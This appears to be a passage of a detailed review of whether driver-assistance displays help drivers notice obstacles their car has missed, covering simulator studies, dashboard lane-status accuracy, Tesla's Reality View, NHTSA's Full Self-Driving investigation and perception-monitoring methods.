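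Trust followed a different pattern. The average trust rating was 46. Drivers rated their trust about 16 points higher with the planned path display than with no display, and 21 points higher with both the path and object displays. The object display alone did not raise trust significantly.

These drivers gave their ratings just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard. They may have meant that they could rely on the display to show what the car was about to do, which would be reasonable. But if they meant that they trusted the car itself more, the result is worrying, because the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle had rated their trust much higher than those who avoided it.

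Display type had no significant effect on takeover success (p = 0.2). The statistical model also included the awareness ratings, so it would have missed any benefit that came through awareness. Comparing takeover rates across the four groups directly would avoid this problem, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. For the timing of takeovers, they started with a larger set of possible predictors and removed those that contributed little, and the final model does not include display type.

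Lighting and visibility mattered far more. Drivers took over about 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.59 seconds later at night. Each extra point of self-rated awareness went with a takeover 0.16 seconds earlier. If awareness caused the earlier takeovers, the 0.61-point gain from the object display would make drivers take over about a tenth of a second earlier.

### A benefit that depends on self-ratings

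Wang and colleagues base their claim of a benefit on a path analysis, which splits a display's effect on takeover success into two parts. The indirect part is the effect through awareness. It equals the display's estimated effect on awareness multiplied by the estimated association between awareness and takeover success. For the object display, that is 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43. The direct part is any remaining effect of the display on takeover success.

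For all three displays, only the indirect part was statistically significant. Adding the direct and indirect parts gives an estimate of each display's total effect. The numbers are on the model's own scale and are not percentages.

| Display | Through awareness | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

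Showing the planned path brings no benefit, because the display's direct effect cancels the gain through awareness. The object display does best, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its direct effect runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the true direct effect could wipe out the gain of 0.43 or more than double it. Wang and colleagues describe the results as consistent with displays working entirely through awareness, but the results are also consistent with displays that don't help.

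The link between awareness and takeovers is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers assigned displays to drivers, so the displays probably caused the difference in awareness ratings between groups. But they could not assign awareness, and careful drivers may both feel more aware and take over more often, whichever display they have. Drivers also rated their awareness after the event, when they knew how it had turned out. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian has more reason to report having understood the situation than one who has just hit a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias such ratings.

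A display full of labelled boxes could also make drivers feel well informed without helping them find an object that has no box. In a simulator study described in Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than when they drove themselves.

Wang and colleagues recorded brain activity to get a more objective sign of awareness. Higher ratings went with weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Weaker alpha waves there are a common sign of visual attention, which suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in attention. But the model that included this link explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in alpha waves, and the researchers could not fit a model in which the displays changed brain activity by raising awareness.

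### How far can 48 drivers settle it?

The experiment had only twelve drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Wang and colleagues calculated that they had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type. The lack of a significant effect on takeovers is therefore weak evidence that the displays do nothing.

The drivers also knew to expect failures. Before the experiment, each had practised with their display and experienced one silent failure, and they then experienced six more in a single drive. This preparation probably raised takeover rates in every group, including the one without a display, which would leave less room for a display to improve them.

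The paper also has two inconsistencies. Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should give 288 outcomes, but Wang and colleagues report 218 in their summary of results and do not explain the difference. In the results, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night, but in the discussion Wang and colleagues write that awareness was higher at night and attribute this to extra vigilance in the dark. Drivers were more likely to tense their arm or leg muscles at night, which fits that explanation, but they also took over less often and later. Wang and colleagues probably reversed the result in the discussion.

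Wang and colleagues also do not report how often drivers using each display intervened when nothing was wrong, although the simulator recorded this. A display that made people brake for every parked car would score well on a count of successes but be useless on the road.

### Can drivers read what is missing?

Drivers can use an object's absence from the display only if they understand what it means. In the IIHS study of the Mercedes display, most of the 80 volunteers struggled to understand why the icon stayed grey when a vehicle was still out of range, whether or not they had received a short orientation to the icons.

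The volunteers also had to say whether lane centring was active and, if it was not, explain why. The orientation did help here: most people without it failed to recognise when lane centring was inactive, while many who had received it got this right. Those who had received it were also more likely to use the correct icon, but even they often couldn't give the reason lane centring had stopped, such as faded lane markings.

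Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in their peer-reviewed paper, *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*. Training helped people notice changes in lane centring but not in cruise control, and only moderately improved their understanding of the system's limits. Drivers evidently learn what an icon means more easily than they learn to work out what the car has failed to detect.

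This experiment tested one small dashboard icon rather than boxes drawn around vehicles on the windscreen. A missing box around a truck straight ahead might be easier to interpret than a grey car on the dashboard, because the driver can see which vehicle the system has missed. However, the volunteers only had to watch short videos and read the display, which is much easier than checking it during an hour of driving.

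### Showing where the car is about to go

The clearest evidence that a display can help drivers catch a missed obstacle comes from an earlier experiment in which 48 Toyota employees supervised a simulated car on an urban expressway with their hands off the wheel. The researchers had told them that the car's abilities were limited and that they should watch the traffic and take over if necessary.

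Half of the drivers had a small windscreen display with three markers, which showed where in the lane the car would be one, two and three seconds later. The other half saw an arrow, but only when the planned path changed. Both displays also showed a yellow triangle 8.2 seconds before the car would reach an object it had detected. The car drove for about 20 minutes and steered around an obstacle by itself. It then failed to detect another obstacle, so neither display showed a triangle or a swerve.

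| Result | Path always visible | Arrow only for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Average time left when they gripped the wheel | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Average time left when they took over the steering | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |

These are actual collisions and reaction times, so the result does not depend on how drivers rated themselves. Both groups could have noticed that the triangle had not appeared, but 10 of the 23 drivers with the arrow display still hit the object. They may not have noticed that the triangle was missing, or they may have noticed and waited.

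The markers helped even before they reached the obstacle. Drivers gripped the wheel an average of four seconds before impact, when the farthest marker was still a second short of the object. They had already watched the car steer around an obstacle, so they may have expected the markers to move sideways and become suspicious when the markers stayed in the middle of the lane. If so, the display worked because drivers had learned what a normal response looks like.

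The experiment had no group without a display, so it shows only that the markers worked better than the arrow. The researchers also excluded four drivers because of abnormal data, three of them from the group with the markers. If those three had all hit the object and the fourth driver had avoided it, the success rates would have been 79 and 58 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers left open whether the benefit would last once drivers got used to the display.

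In an experiment with a Level 2 car, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) displayed the car's planned path over the driver's view of the road (*Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*). *Walking the Line*, an earlier account from Jung's research group, presents such a display as a way for drivers to notice a coming crash when the car does not ask them to take over. Wang and colleagues report that the projected path improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

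*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) tested a windscreen display for driving in town that placed information where it was relevant in the driver's view. Each of the 52 participants experienced one failure of speed control and one of steering, in varying order and without a request to take over. Those with the windscreen display took over sooner and crashed less often than those with the ordinary display. They also spent less of their time looking at the instrument cluster, which fits the idea that not having to look down saves time.

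However, so many drivers crashed with either display that the researchers concluded a car in town needs a fallback other than the driver. Among drivers who avoided a crash, those with the windscreen display did not handle the takeover any better. The experiment tested the display as a whole, so it can't show which piece of information accounted for the difference.

Drivers can generally interpret a planned path when they have time to study it. In an online experiment, 394 Australian drivers looked at photos of traffic with a coloured path drawn on the road and decided whether a human needed to intervene. They were right 87 per cent of the time. But nobody saw the photos without a path, so the experiment did not measure how much the path helped. The instructions also told the drivers to answer yes whenever the path looked unsafe.

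The same experiment found no benefit from adding boxes around other road users. But it did not test missing boxes, because the boxes were the same whether the path was safe or led to a crash. Participants took 4.8 seconds on average to judge an unsafe path, including the time to move the cursor and click. A driver at motorway speed who waits for the car to start braking has about three seconds.

### Showing how sure the car is

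Colley and colleagues summarise three experiments that displayed the car's uncertainty instead of its detections. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used abstract bars, and drivers who saw them took control sooner and trusted the automation less. Beller and colleagues (2013) used a simple symbol with human features, which raised situation awareness and trust. Kunze and colleagues (2018) compared ways of marking uncertainty directly on the driver's view, and found hue especially effective at conveying urgency.

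Drivers in Helldin's experiment trusted the car less and acted earlier, which is what supervising it requires. The higher trust in Beller's experiment may also be reasonable, because drivers who know that the car will show its uncertainty can trust it more the rest of the time. But that trust is justified only if the display signals uncertainty whenever the system fails, and the system can classify a blocked lane as empty with high confidence.

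He, Kanaan and Donmez compared a display that reported only on the car's own abilities, showing takeover requests and whether the automation could cope, with one that also showed information about the surrounding traffic. The first display made drivers rely more on the automation and hindered them in anticipating what would happen on the road, apparently because they took it as a reason to watch the road less. The second helped drivers anticipate and rely on the automation more appropriately. The experiment did not test objects the car had missed.

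### Trust is a different result

Much of the research on these displays, a good deal of it by Colley's group, measures trust, comfort or acceptance. In one of the group's experiments, colouring the objects the car had recognised, including road users, raised situation awareness without changing trust or mental effort. In another, showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. Colley and Rukzio (2021) compared four ways of explaining a critical situation to 20 people in virtual reality, and all four raised trust.

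These experiments were mostly about passengers who don't have to supervise, so they can't show whether a Level 2 driver would catch a failure. In a 2026 study by Colley and colleagues, 74 people rated windscreen displays over three days, but the study did not measure takeovers either. The first-day ratings were similar in all groups, including the one with no display.

In the Australian photo experiment, boxes did not help people decide when to intervene. But in a video version, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), people who saw boxes rated the display as more useful and were more willing to use an automated car. Showing the planned path also reduced stress. A carmaker that tested only how much customers liked the boxes would have good reason to include them, but no evidence that they prevent crashes.

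However, a display can also lower trust when the path is unsafe. In the photo experiment, people rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.2 when it was unsafe. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that showing a planned path raised trust even after failures. The difference may come from the questions used. People in the photo experiment were asked whether the car could handle the particular scene ahead, while Wang and colleagues used a general scale of trust in automated driving. A driver could distrust the next manoeuvre and still have more trust overall in a car that shows it beforehand.

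### Which displays led to more or earlier takeovers?

The table separates what drivers did from how much they trusted the car.

| Display | Compared with | Takeovers | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path always visible (Toyota employees) | Arrow for path changes | More, and about 1.1 s earlier | None reported |
| Windscreen information (*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*) | Ordinary display | Earlier, with fewer crashes | Higher |
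| Uncertainty bars (Helldin and colleagues) | No uncertainty shown | Earlier | Lower |
| Detected objects (Wang and colleagues) | No display | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Planned path (Wang and colleagues) | No display | No significant effect | Higher |
| Objects and path (Wang and colleagues) | No display | No significant effect | Higher |

Displaying the planned path has the best support, but the two main tests gave conflicting results, perhaps because their conditions differed. The Toyota employees encountered one object the system missed, after 20 minutes on an expressway, and had earlier seen the car avoid another. Wang's drivers encountered six failures at low speed in town, half of them involving hazards that were hidden until late. Displaying the path can't reveal a conflict with a pedestrian nobody can see yet. Wang's drivers had also practised a failure beforehand,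 so those without a display were already alert.

A path may also work better than boxes, because a line running into an obstacle is easier to notice than a missing box, but no experiment has shown that it does. Wang and colleagues tested both displays and found no significant difference in takeovers, but their study had too few drivers to detect a moderate difference.

All the evidence of better takeovers comes from simulators, mostly from drivers who were new to the display and drove too briefly to have much time to get bored. A displayed path could help less after months of always being right, because drivers would look at it less, or it could help more if experience makes an unusual path easier to notice. To find out, researchers would need to follow owners for months and then stage a single missed obstacle without warning, which they could do safely only in a simulator or on a closed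 track.

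## Does the car show or say when it cannot see?

Often the car does neither. In the simulator experiments, the researchers controlled both the display and the failure, so a box missing from the display always meant a missed object. In a real car, the display may not match what the steering software detects, and a warning about poor visibility can come too late or not at all. The best measurements so far cover lane markings, and they suggest that some dashboards fail to show about half of the moments when the markings are hard to detect. NHTSA is investigating a similar problem in Teslas whose cameras were affected by glare, fog or dust.

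### How often does the dashboard report a lost lane?

Many cars show whether their lane-keeping function has detected the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* checked this status against about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of real driving in 13 models. The recordings came from rental cars around Tampa, Florida, and from volunteers across the United States. A comma.ai device on each car's windscreen logged the status the car sent to its own lane display. The device also recorded the confidence level that openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, assigned to its detection of the same lane lines.

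In half of the episodes where openpilot's confidence stayed below 0.5 for at least two seconds, the car never reported a lost lane. In the other half, it usually reported one within the first second, so the main problem was missing reports rather than slow ones.

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated share of degraded seconds the car reported | 46% | 44% | 79% |
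| 95% confidence interval | 20–67% | 33–63% | 75–89% |
| Low-confidence episodes the car never reported | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Unreported low-confidence seconds per hour | 271 | 209 | 37 |

For all the cars together, the estimated share was 47 per cent. Honda's better result comes from 80 one-minute clips of a single model, and the makes were driven on different roads. The result also depends on the researchers' cutoff, because the Honda sends a probability to its display and they counted anything below 0.5 as "not detected". If the dashboard symbol changes at a different value, the study did not measure what Honda drivers see.

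The cars also reported lost lanes when the markings were probably easy to detect. Only 30 per cent of "not detected" reports came during degraded seconds. Toyota's status showed a lost lane in 31 per cent of seconds on clear markings but only 21 per cent on faded ones. A driver who often sees the symbol change on a well-marked road has good reason to ignore it. Drivers steered hard more often after a "not detected" report, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for bends.

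In 78 per cent of the seconds when openpilot's confidence was low and the car reported nothing, the driver was already steering, mostly through sharp turns. In the other 22 per cent, or 48 seconds per hour, the driver left the steering to the car. Over the next three seconds, the typical spread in the car's position within its lane was 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 after seconds in which both systems detected the lines. After adjusting for speed, bends and car model, the researchers put the increase at about 60 per cent.

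Some of that wandering may be measurement error, because openpilot worked out the car's position from the same lines it had trouble detecting. The researchers point out that the difference was as large on clear markings and in daylight. But openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too, so only an independent measurement of the car's path could show how much of the wandering was real.

### How to estimate misses without knowing the truth

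Nobody recorded when the lane markings were actually hard to detect, so the researchers used a latent-class model, a method from medical statistics for judging several imperfect tests when no perfect one exists. The model treats "degraded" as a hidden yes-or-no state and infers it from three signals: whether the car reports a lost lane, whether openpilot's confidence is low, and whether the driver steers hard within three seconds.

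Each signal has a sensitivity Se, the probability that it indicates trouble in a degraded second, and a specificity Sp, the probability that it stays quiet in a good one. Let π be the share of seconds that are degraded. If the signals make their errors independently, all three indicate trouble with probability:

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

Similar formulas give the shares of the other seven combinations of signals. The eight shares must add up to 100 per cent, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: π, three sensitivities and three specificities. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

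| Signal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Car reports a lost lane | 47% | 84% |
| openpilot's confidence is low | 80% | 99% |
| Driver steers hard | 29% | 94% |

The model estimated that the lane markings were degraded in 13 per cent of seconds. In some seconds, the car reports a lane, openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. Degraded seconds with this pattern make up 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or 3.9 per cent of all seconds. Good seconds with the same pattern make up 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or 0.7 per cent. The model therefore estimates that the markings are degraded about 85 per cent of the time when this pattern occurs.

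The model gives openpilot's signal the most weight because it is more closely associated with each of the other two signals than they are with each other. The result is therefore close to a simple count of how often the car reported a lost lane when openpilot's confidence was low. It did so in 1,818 of 4,054 seconds, or 45 per cent. The finding depends on openpilot's confidence being a reliable guide to whether the car can detect the lane. The car's own camera and software may sometimes detect a lane that openpilot can't, and then "detected" is a correct report.

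The errors may not be independent either. A scene that is hard for one camera is often hard for the other, which would make the dashboard look better than it is. When the researchers allowed for such a link, the estimated share of reported seconds fell from 47 per cent to between 39 and 45. They did not test for a link between openpilot's confidence and hard steering. Both are connected with bends, so some of the seconds the model classifies as degraded may be sharp turns. The 45 per cent count doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the driver's steering.

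### Why lane results may not carry over to obstacles

The recordings come from drives in which lane keeping was difficult. On ordinary roads, degraded seconds are rarer, so an even larger share of lost-lane reports would be false. If 1 per cent of seconds were degraded and the dashboard's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 3 per cent of its lost-lane reports would be correct.

A car can report that it hasn't detected a lane because most roads have lane markings, so finding none may mean something is wrong. But lanes are usually clear of obstacles, so when the software misses one, its output looks normal. The car can't report that it missed a trailer unless something else indicates that a trailer is there. Displays are therefore likely to reveal less about missed obstacles than about lost lanes, though nobody has measured this on production cars.

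The researchers suggest applying their method to the indicators that show drivers whether cruise control and emergency braking are available. That would not measure missed obstacles, because emergency braking can be available and still fail to detect a stopped truck. A direct test would need a second set of sensors, preferably including lidar, and access to the list of objects the car detected.

### When the screen and the driving software disagree

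A trailer's absence from the screen is good evidence that the car missed it only if the screen and the driving software use the same detections. In a system that detects objects and plans its driving in separate steps, one list of objects can feed both. An end-to-end network turns camera images into steering and speed without necessarily producing such a list. To show objects on the screen, engineers have to add outputs that identify and locate them, or train a separate network to do it. Even if the display and driving outputs share their early processing, they are trained for different tasks, so one can respond to a trailer when the other does not.

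| Is the trailer on the screen? | Does the driving software respond? | Effect on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The screen explains why the car is braking |
| No | Yes | The driver may brake unnecessarily, or learn to ignore gaps on the screen |
| Yes | No | The driver has a false reason to wait |
| No | No | The driver can notice the miss |

The most dangerous of these failures is when the screen shows a trailer but the car will not brake for it, because the display reassures the driver when the driver needs to step in. The lawsuit over the Key Largo crash alleges that the car similarly detected a parked vehicle but did not act.

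The screen can show a vehicle that the driver's car is not going to brake for, even when the display and the braking system use the same detections. Objects that flicker look bad on a screen, so a designer may keep each one visible for a short time after its last detection. Suppose that time is half a second and the software detects a stopped car in 30 per cent of frames, at 36 frames a second. If each frame is an independent trial, the stopped car would vanish from the screen only about once a minute. If the braking system required five detections in a row before it responded, that would take about 16 seconds on average.

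A designer may also leave distant or minor objects off the display to keep it readable. This causes the opposite error, in which the driver sees a gap where the car has detected an object.

### Tesla's generated view of the street

Version 15 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, gives the driver a new display called Reality View. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes it as a virtual camera that follows the car through a recreated street and shows the car's planned turns and parking spots. According to the release notes, reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), Tesla is "replacing explicit model signals with a single end-to-end visualization". Musk called it "real-time AI video generation" in a post that Teslarati reprints.

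"Explicit model signals" probably means the detected objects and lanes from which Tesla drew the earlier scene. If so, the change makes missing objects harder to interpret. When the scene was drawn from a list of detected objects, a missing truck meant either that the software had not listed it or that the designers had chosen not to draw it. A video generator produces a picture that resembles its training data, so it could fill in plain road where debris is lying or draw a vehicle that does not exist. It might also do better than the old scene by showing objects that have no class, because it isn't limited to a fixed set of graphics. Tesla does not appear to have published tests of either possibility.

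Early impressions are consistent with the image being only partly reliable. Teslarati's reviewer found the scenery very realistic but noticed it shifting as the car moved, and wrote that signs made it obvious the image was not stitched together from the cameras.

BGR's *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* suggests that Reality View can help drivers understand how the car perceives the world. This depends on how closely the display is tied to the driving software. The release notes mention a vision encoder, the part of a network that converts images into a more compact form, which Full Self-Driving shares with Tesla's robots. Musk wrote that Tesla could reduce the display's delay by feeding newer "UVE features" into the video generator. If these features come from the shared encoder, the display and the driving software start from the same processed images, though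 they could use them differently.

Musk also conceded that the delay is "a bit high" but gave no figure in seconds. He said Tesla could cut it by roughly 35 per cent. If the delay were half a second, a car at 30 metres per second would travel 15 metres before it showed an object, or about 10 metres after the cut. During the delay, the driver could not tell whether the car had missed the object or had yet to show it.

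Tesla says Reality View is meant to let drivers see and control what the system plans to do, so it is closer to a display of the planned path than to a way of checking what the car perceives. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, objects that it competes with the road for the driver's attention.

### Does the car warn when its cameras are blinded?

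Degradation detection is software that checks whether the cameras can see well enough and warns the driver if they can't. It does not have to detect any particular obstacle. Low sun or a fog bank may affect the cameras for many seconds, so the warning can come before there is anything to hit. Tesla introduced such a system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The upgrade could give NHTSA a basis for seeking a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

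In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs a warning at least 3.9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle to stop in time. Such a driver could not even start braking after a warning in the last second. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the alert was late or absent. In each of these, Full Self-Driving also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the driver got neither braking nor a useful warning.

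Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have been warned earlier, not that the crash would have been avoided. There may also have been more than nine such crashes, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

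### A yellow message without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, is more likely to miss a silent message on the screen. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had studied the effect on drivers.

False alarms are one possible reason, though Tesla has not publicly confirmed it. If a system wrongly reported poor visibility in one second out of 1,000, and each error triggered a separate alert, it would interrupt the driver 3.6 times an hour. NHTSA asked for the number of correct warnings, misses and false alarms for two versions of the software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for the cut-offs Tesla chose. Those counts would show how many dangerous moments the company accepted to reduce needless alerts.

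The agency also asked Tesla to recreate what the car's screen would have shown just before and during each crash, and to supply drawings of the planned path with the relevant road users. These could show whether the vehicle ahead was missing from the display, and for how long. They would be the first good evidence of whether drivers in real crashes could have noticed from a display, in time to act, that the car had missed an obstacle.

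NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what the system could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including a Tesla post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's manual warns otherwise, but a driver who has read only those statements would have less reason to take over in fog.

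Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the individual crashes and the strategy for keeping drivers engaged. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla intends to recall the cars for any of its changes and, if not, why. Tesla does not appear to have made its answers public.

The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article also describes a crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this. If he was asleep, a silent yellow message would not have alerted him.

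### Why confidence scores cannot reveal a missed object

A carmaker could display the software's confidence, so that drivers know when to be careful. This works for an object that the software has detected but may have misjudged, but not for one it missed entirely, because the software only gives confidence scores to objects it detects.

Suppose a car detects three vehicles with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.97, but misses a trailer across its lane. The average score is 0.95, as it would be if the trailer weren't there. The same problem occurred in the Philadelphia crash, where the Ford's log listed no vehicle for a full second, so a display would have had no low score to show.

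Lowering the cut-off helps only if the network responded weakly to the object. If it gives the side of a trailer and bare asphalt the same score of 0.02, no cut-off can separate them.

Occupancy networks assign a probability to every part of the space around the car, including the part the trailer fills. But if the network estimates a 3 per cent chance that this space is filled, a display would show it as 97 per cent certain to be empty. Because the display would only repeat the network's estimate, it would be wrong when the network misses an obstacle, which is when the driver needs it.

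Some researchers have instead estimated how difficult an image is, or how well a vision system has performed at a given place. Ramanagopal and colleagues note that these methods can't directly flag missed objects. Like degradation detection, they can indicate that a scene is risky, but not that the system has failed to detect a truck in it.

### Comparing one frame with the next

Software can find a particular missed object only if it has a second source of evidence about the same piece of road. Ramanagopal and colleagues looked for differences between successive camera frames, or between the two images of a stereo pair.

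Many of these differences do not come from missed objects. A tracker can slip off a car and follow a piece of background, and an object in the left image may be hidden in the right one. The researchers therefore trained a second program to identify the real misses. It used features such as the suspected object's position and size, its overlap with other detections, and the confidence scores of those detections. They trained this program only on scenes from a computer game and tested it on KITTI, a set of real street recordings.

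The results are average precision scores, which are higher when more of the cases a program ranks as most suspicious are real misses. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Images compared | Treating every difference as a miss | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Successive frames | 0.65–0.87 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Left and right cameras | 0.54–0.81 | 0.77–0.88 |

The ranges cover three detectors. The scores cover only the candidates that the comparison produced, so a score of 0.94 does not mean that the method found 94 per cent of all missed cars. A car that the detector missed in every image never became a candidate. The test also covered only cars, and left out those less than 25 pixels tall, which would include many of the distant vehicles that matter at motorway speed.

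Ramanagopal and colleagues proposed the method mainly for searching recordings from test cars for obstacles the detector missed, which engineers can use to improve it. A warning to the driver would have to meet a higher standard, because it would have to be right within a second or so.

### Comparing one sensor with another

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a monitor for the whole perception system. While the car is driving, it checks whether the outputs of the system's parts are plausible and agree with each other, without examining how each part works. In the paper's simplest example, one module detects obstacles with lidar, another uses a camera, and a third merges the two lists. If the lidar list includes an obstacle that the camera list lacks, at least one of the two detection modules is wrong.

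With only two sources, the monitor can detect a fault but may not be able to identify which source is faulty. A third independent source can resolve this if only one has failed. If two fail in the same way, the monitor may identify the working source as faulty. Antonante and colleagues worked out how many simultaneous faults a system can identify with certainty, depending on its redundancy. Their monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the disagreements. Other versions use probabilities or a neural network trained to recognise patterns of failure.

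These monitors were tested in a driving simulator with Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Some were more accurate than standard methods and, in realistic scenarios, detected the failure early enough for the car to stop before a crash. The monitors typically took less than 5 milliseconds to run, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels less than 15 centimetres. The failures were simulated, and the software is designed for cars with several kinds of sensor, so the results may not apply to driver-assistance systems on the road.

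A car with only cameras has fewer independent sources of data to check against each other. It can compare successive frames or the views of overlapping cameras, but glare or fog may affect all of them at once.

When its sensors disagree, a car could alert the driver instead of braking, since a false alert does less harm than a needless stop. In the simple model in which a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless hard stop, the car should brake once the chance of a real obstacle exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If a needless alert does a hundredth of the harm of a needless stop, the car should alert the driver above about 0.001 per cent. That second threshold is too low, because drivers who hear many false alerts stop responding even to correct ones.

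### Could such checks have caught the known misses?

In the Delray Beach crash, the camera software's output may have shown that it was failing to see the truck. Tesla said that the software did not "consistently" detect the truck, which suggests that it detected the truck in some frames and missed it in others. Comparing frames could have flagged the misses. However, the truck began to cross only about four seconds before impact, so an alert would have left the driver almost no time to react. Automatic braking at the first disagreement between frames would have had a better chance of preventing the crash, since the trailer needed only about two more seconds to clear the lane.

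The Williston log contains no sign that the car ever identified the truck. If the camera missed it in every frame, comparing frames would have revealed nothing. Comparing camera and radar could have helped only if the radar received a usable echo, and the log doesn't show that it did.

In Philadelphia, the camera and radar probably gave conflicting readings about the stopped car, but only in the last 0.4 seconds before the crash, when it was too late to stop.
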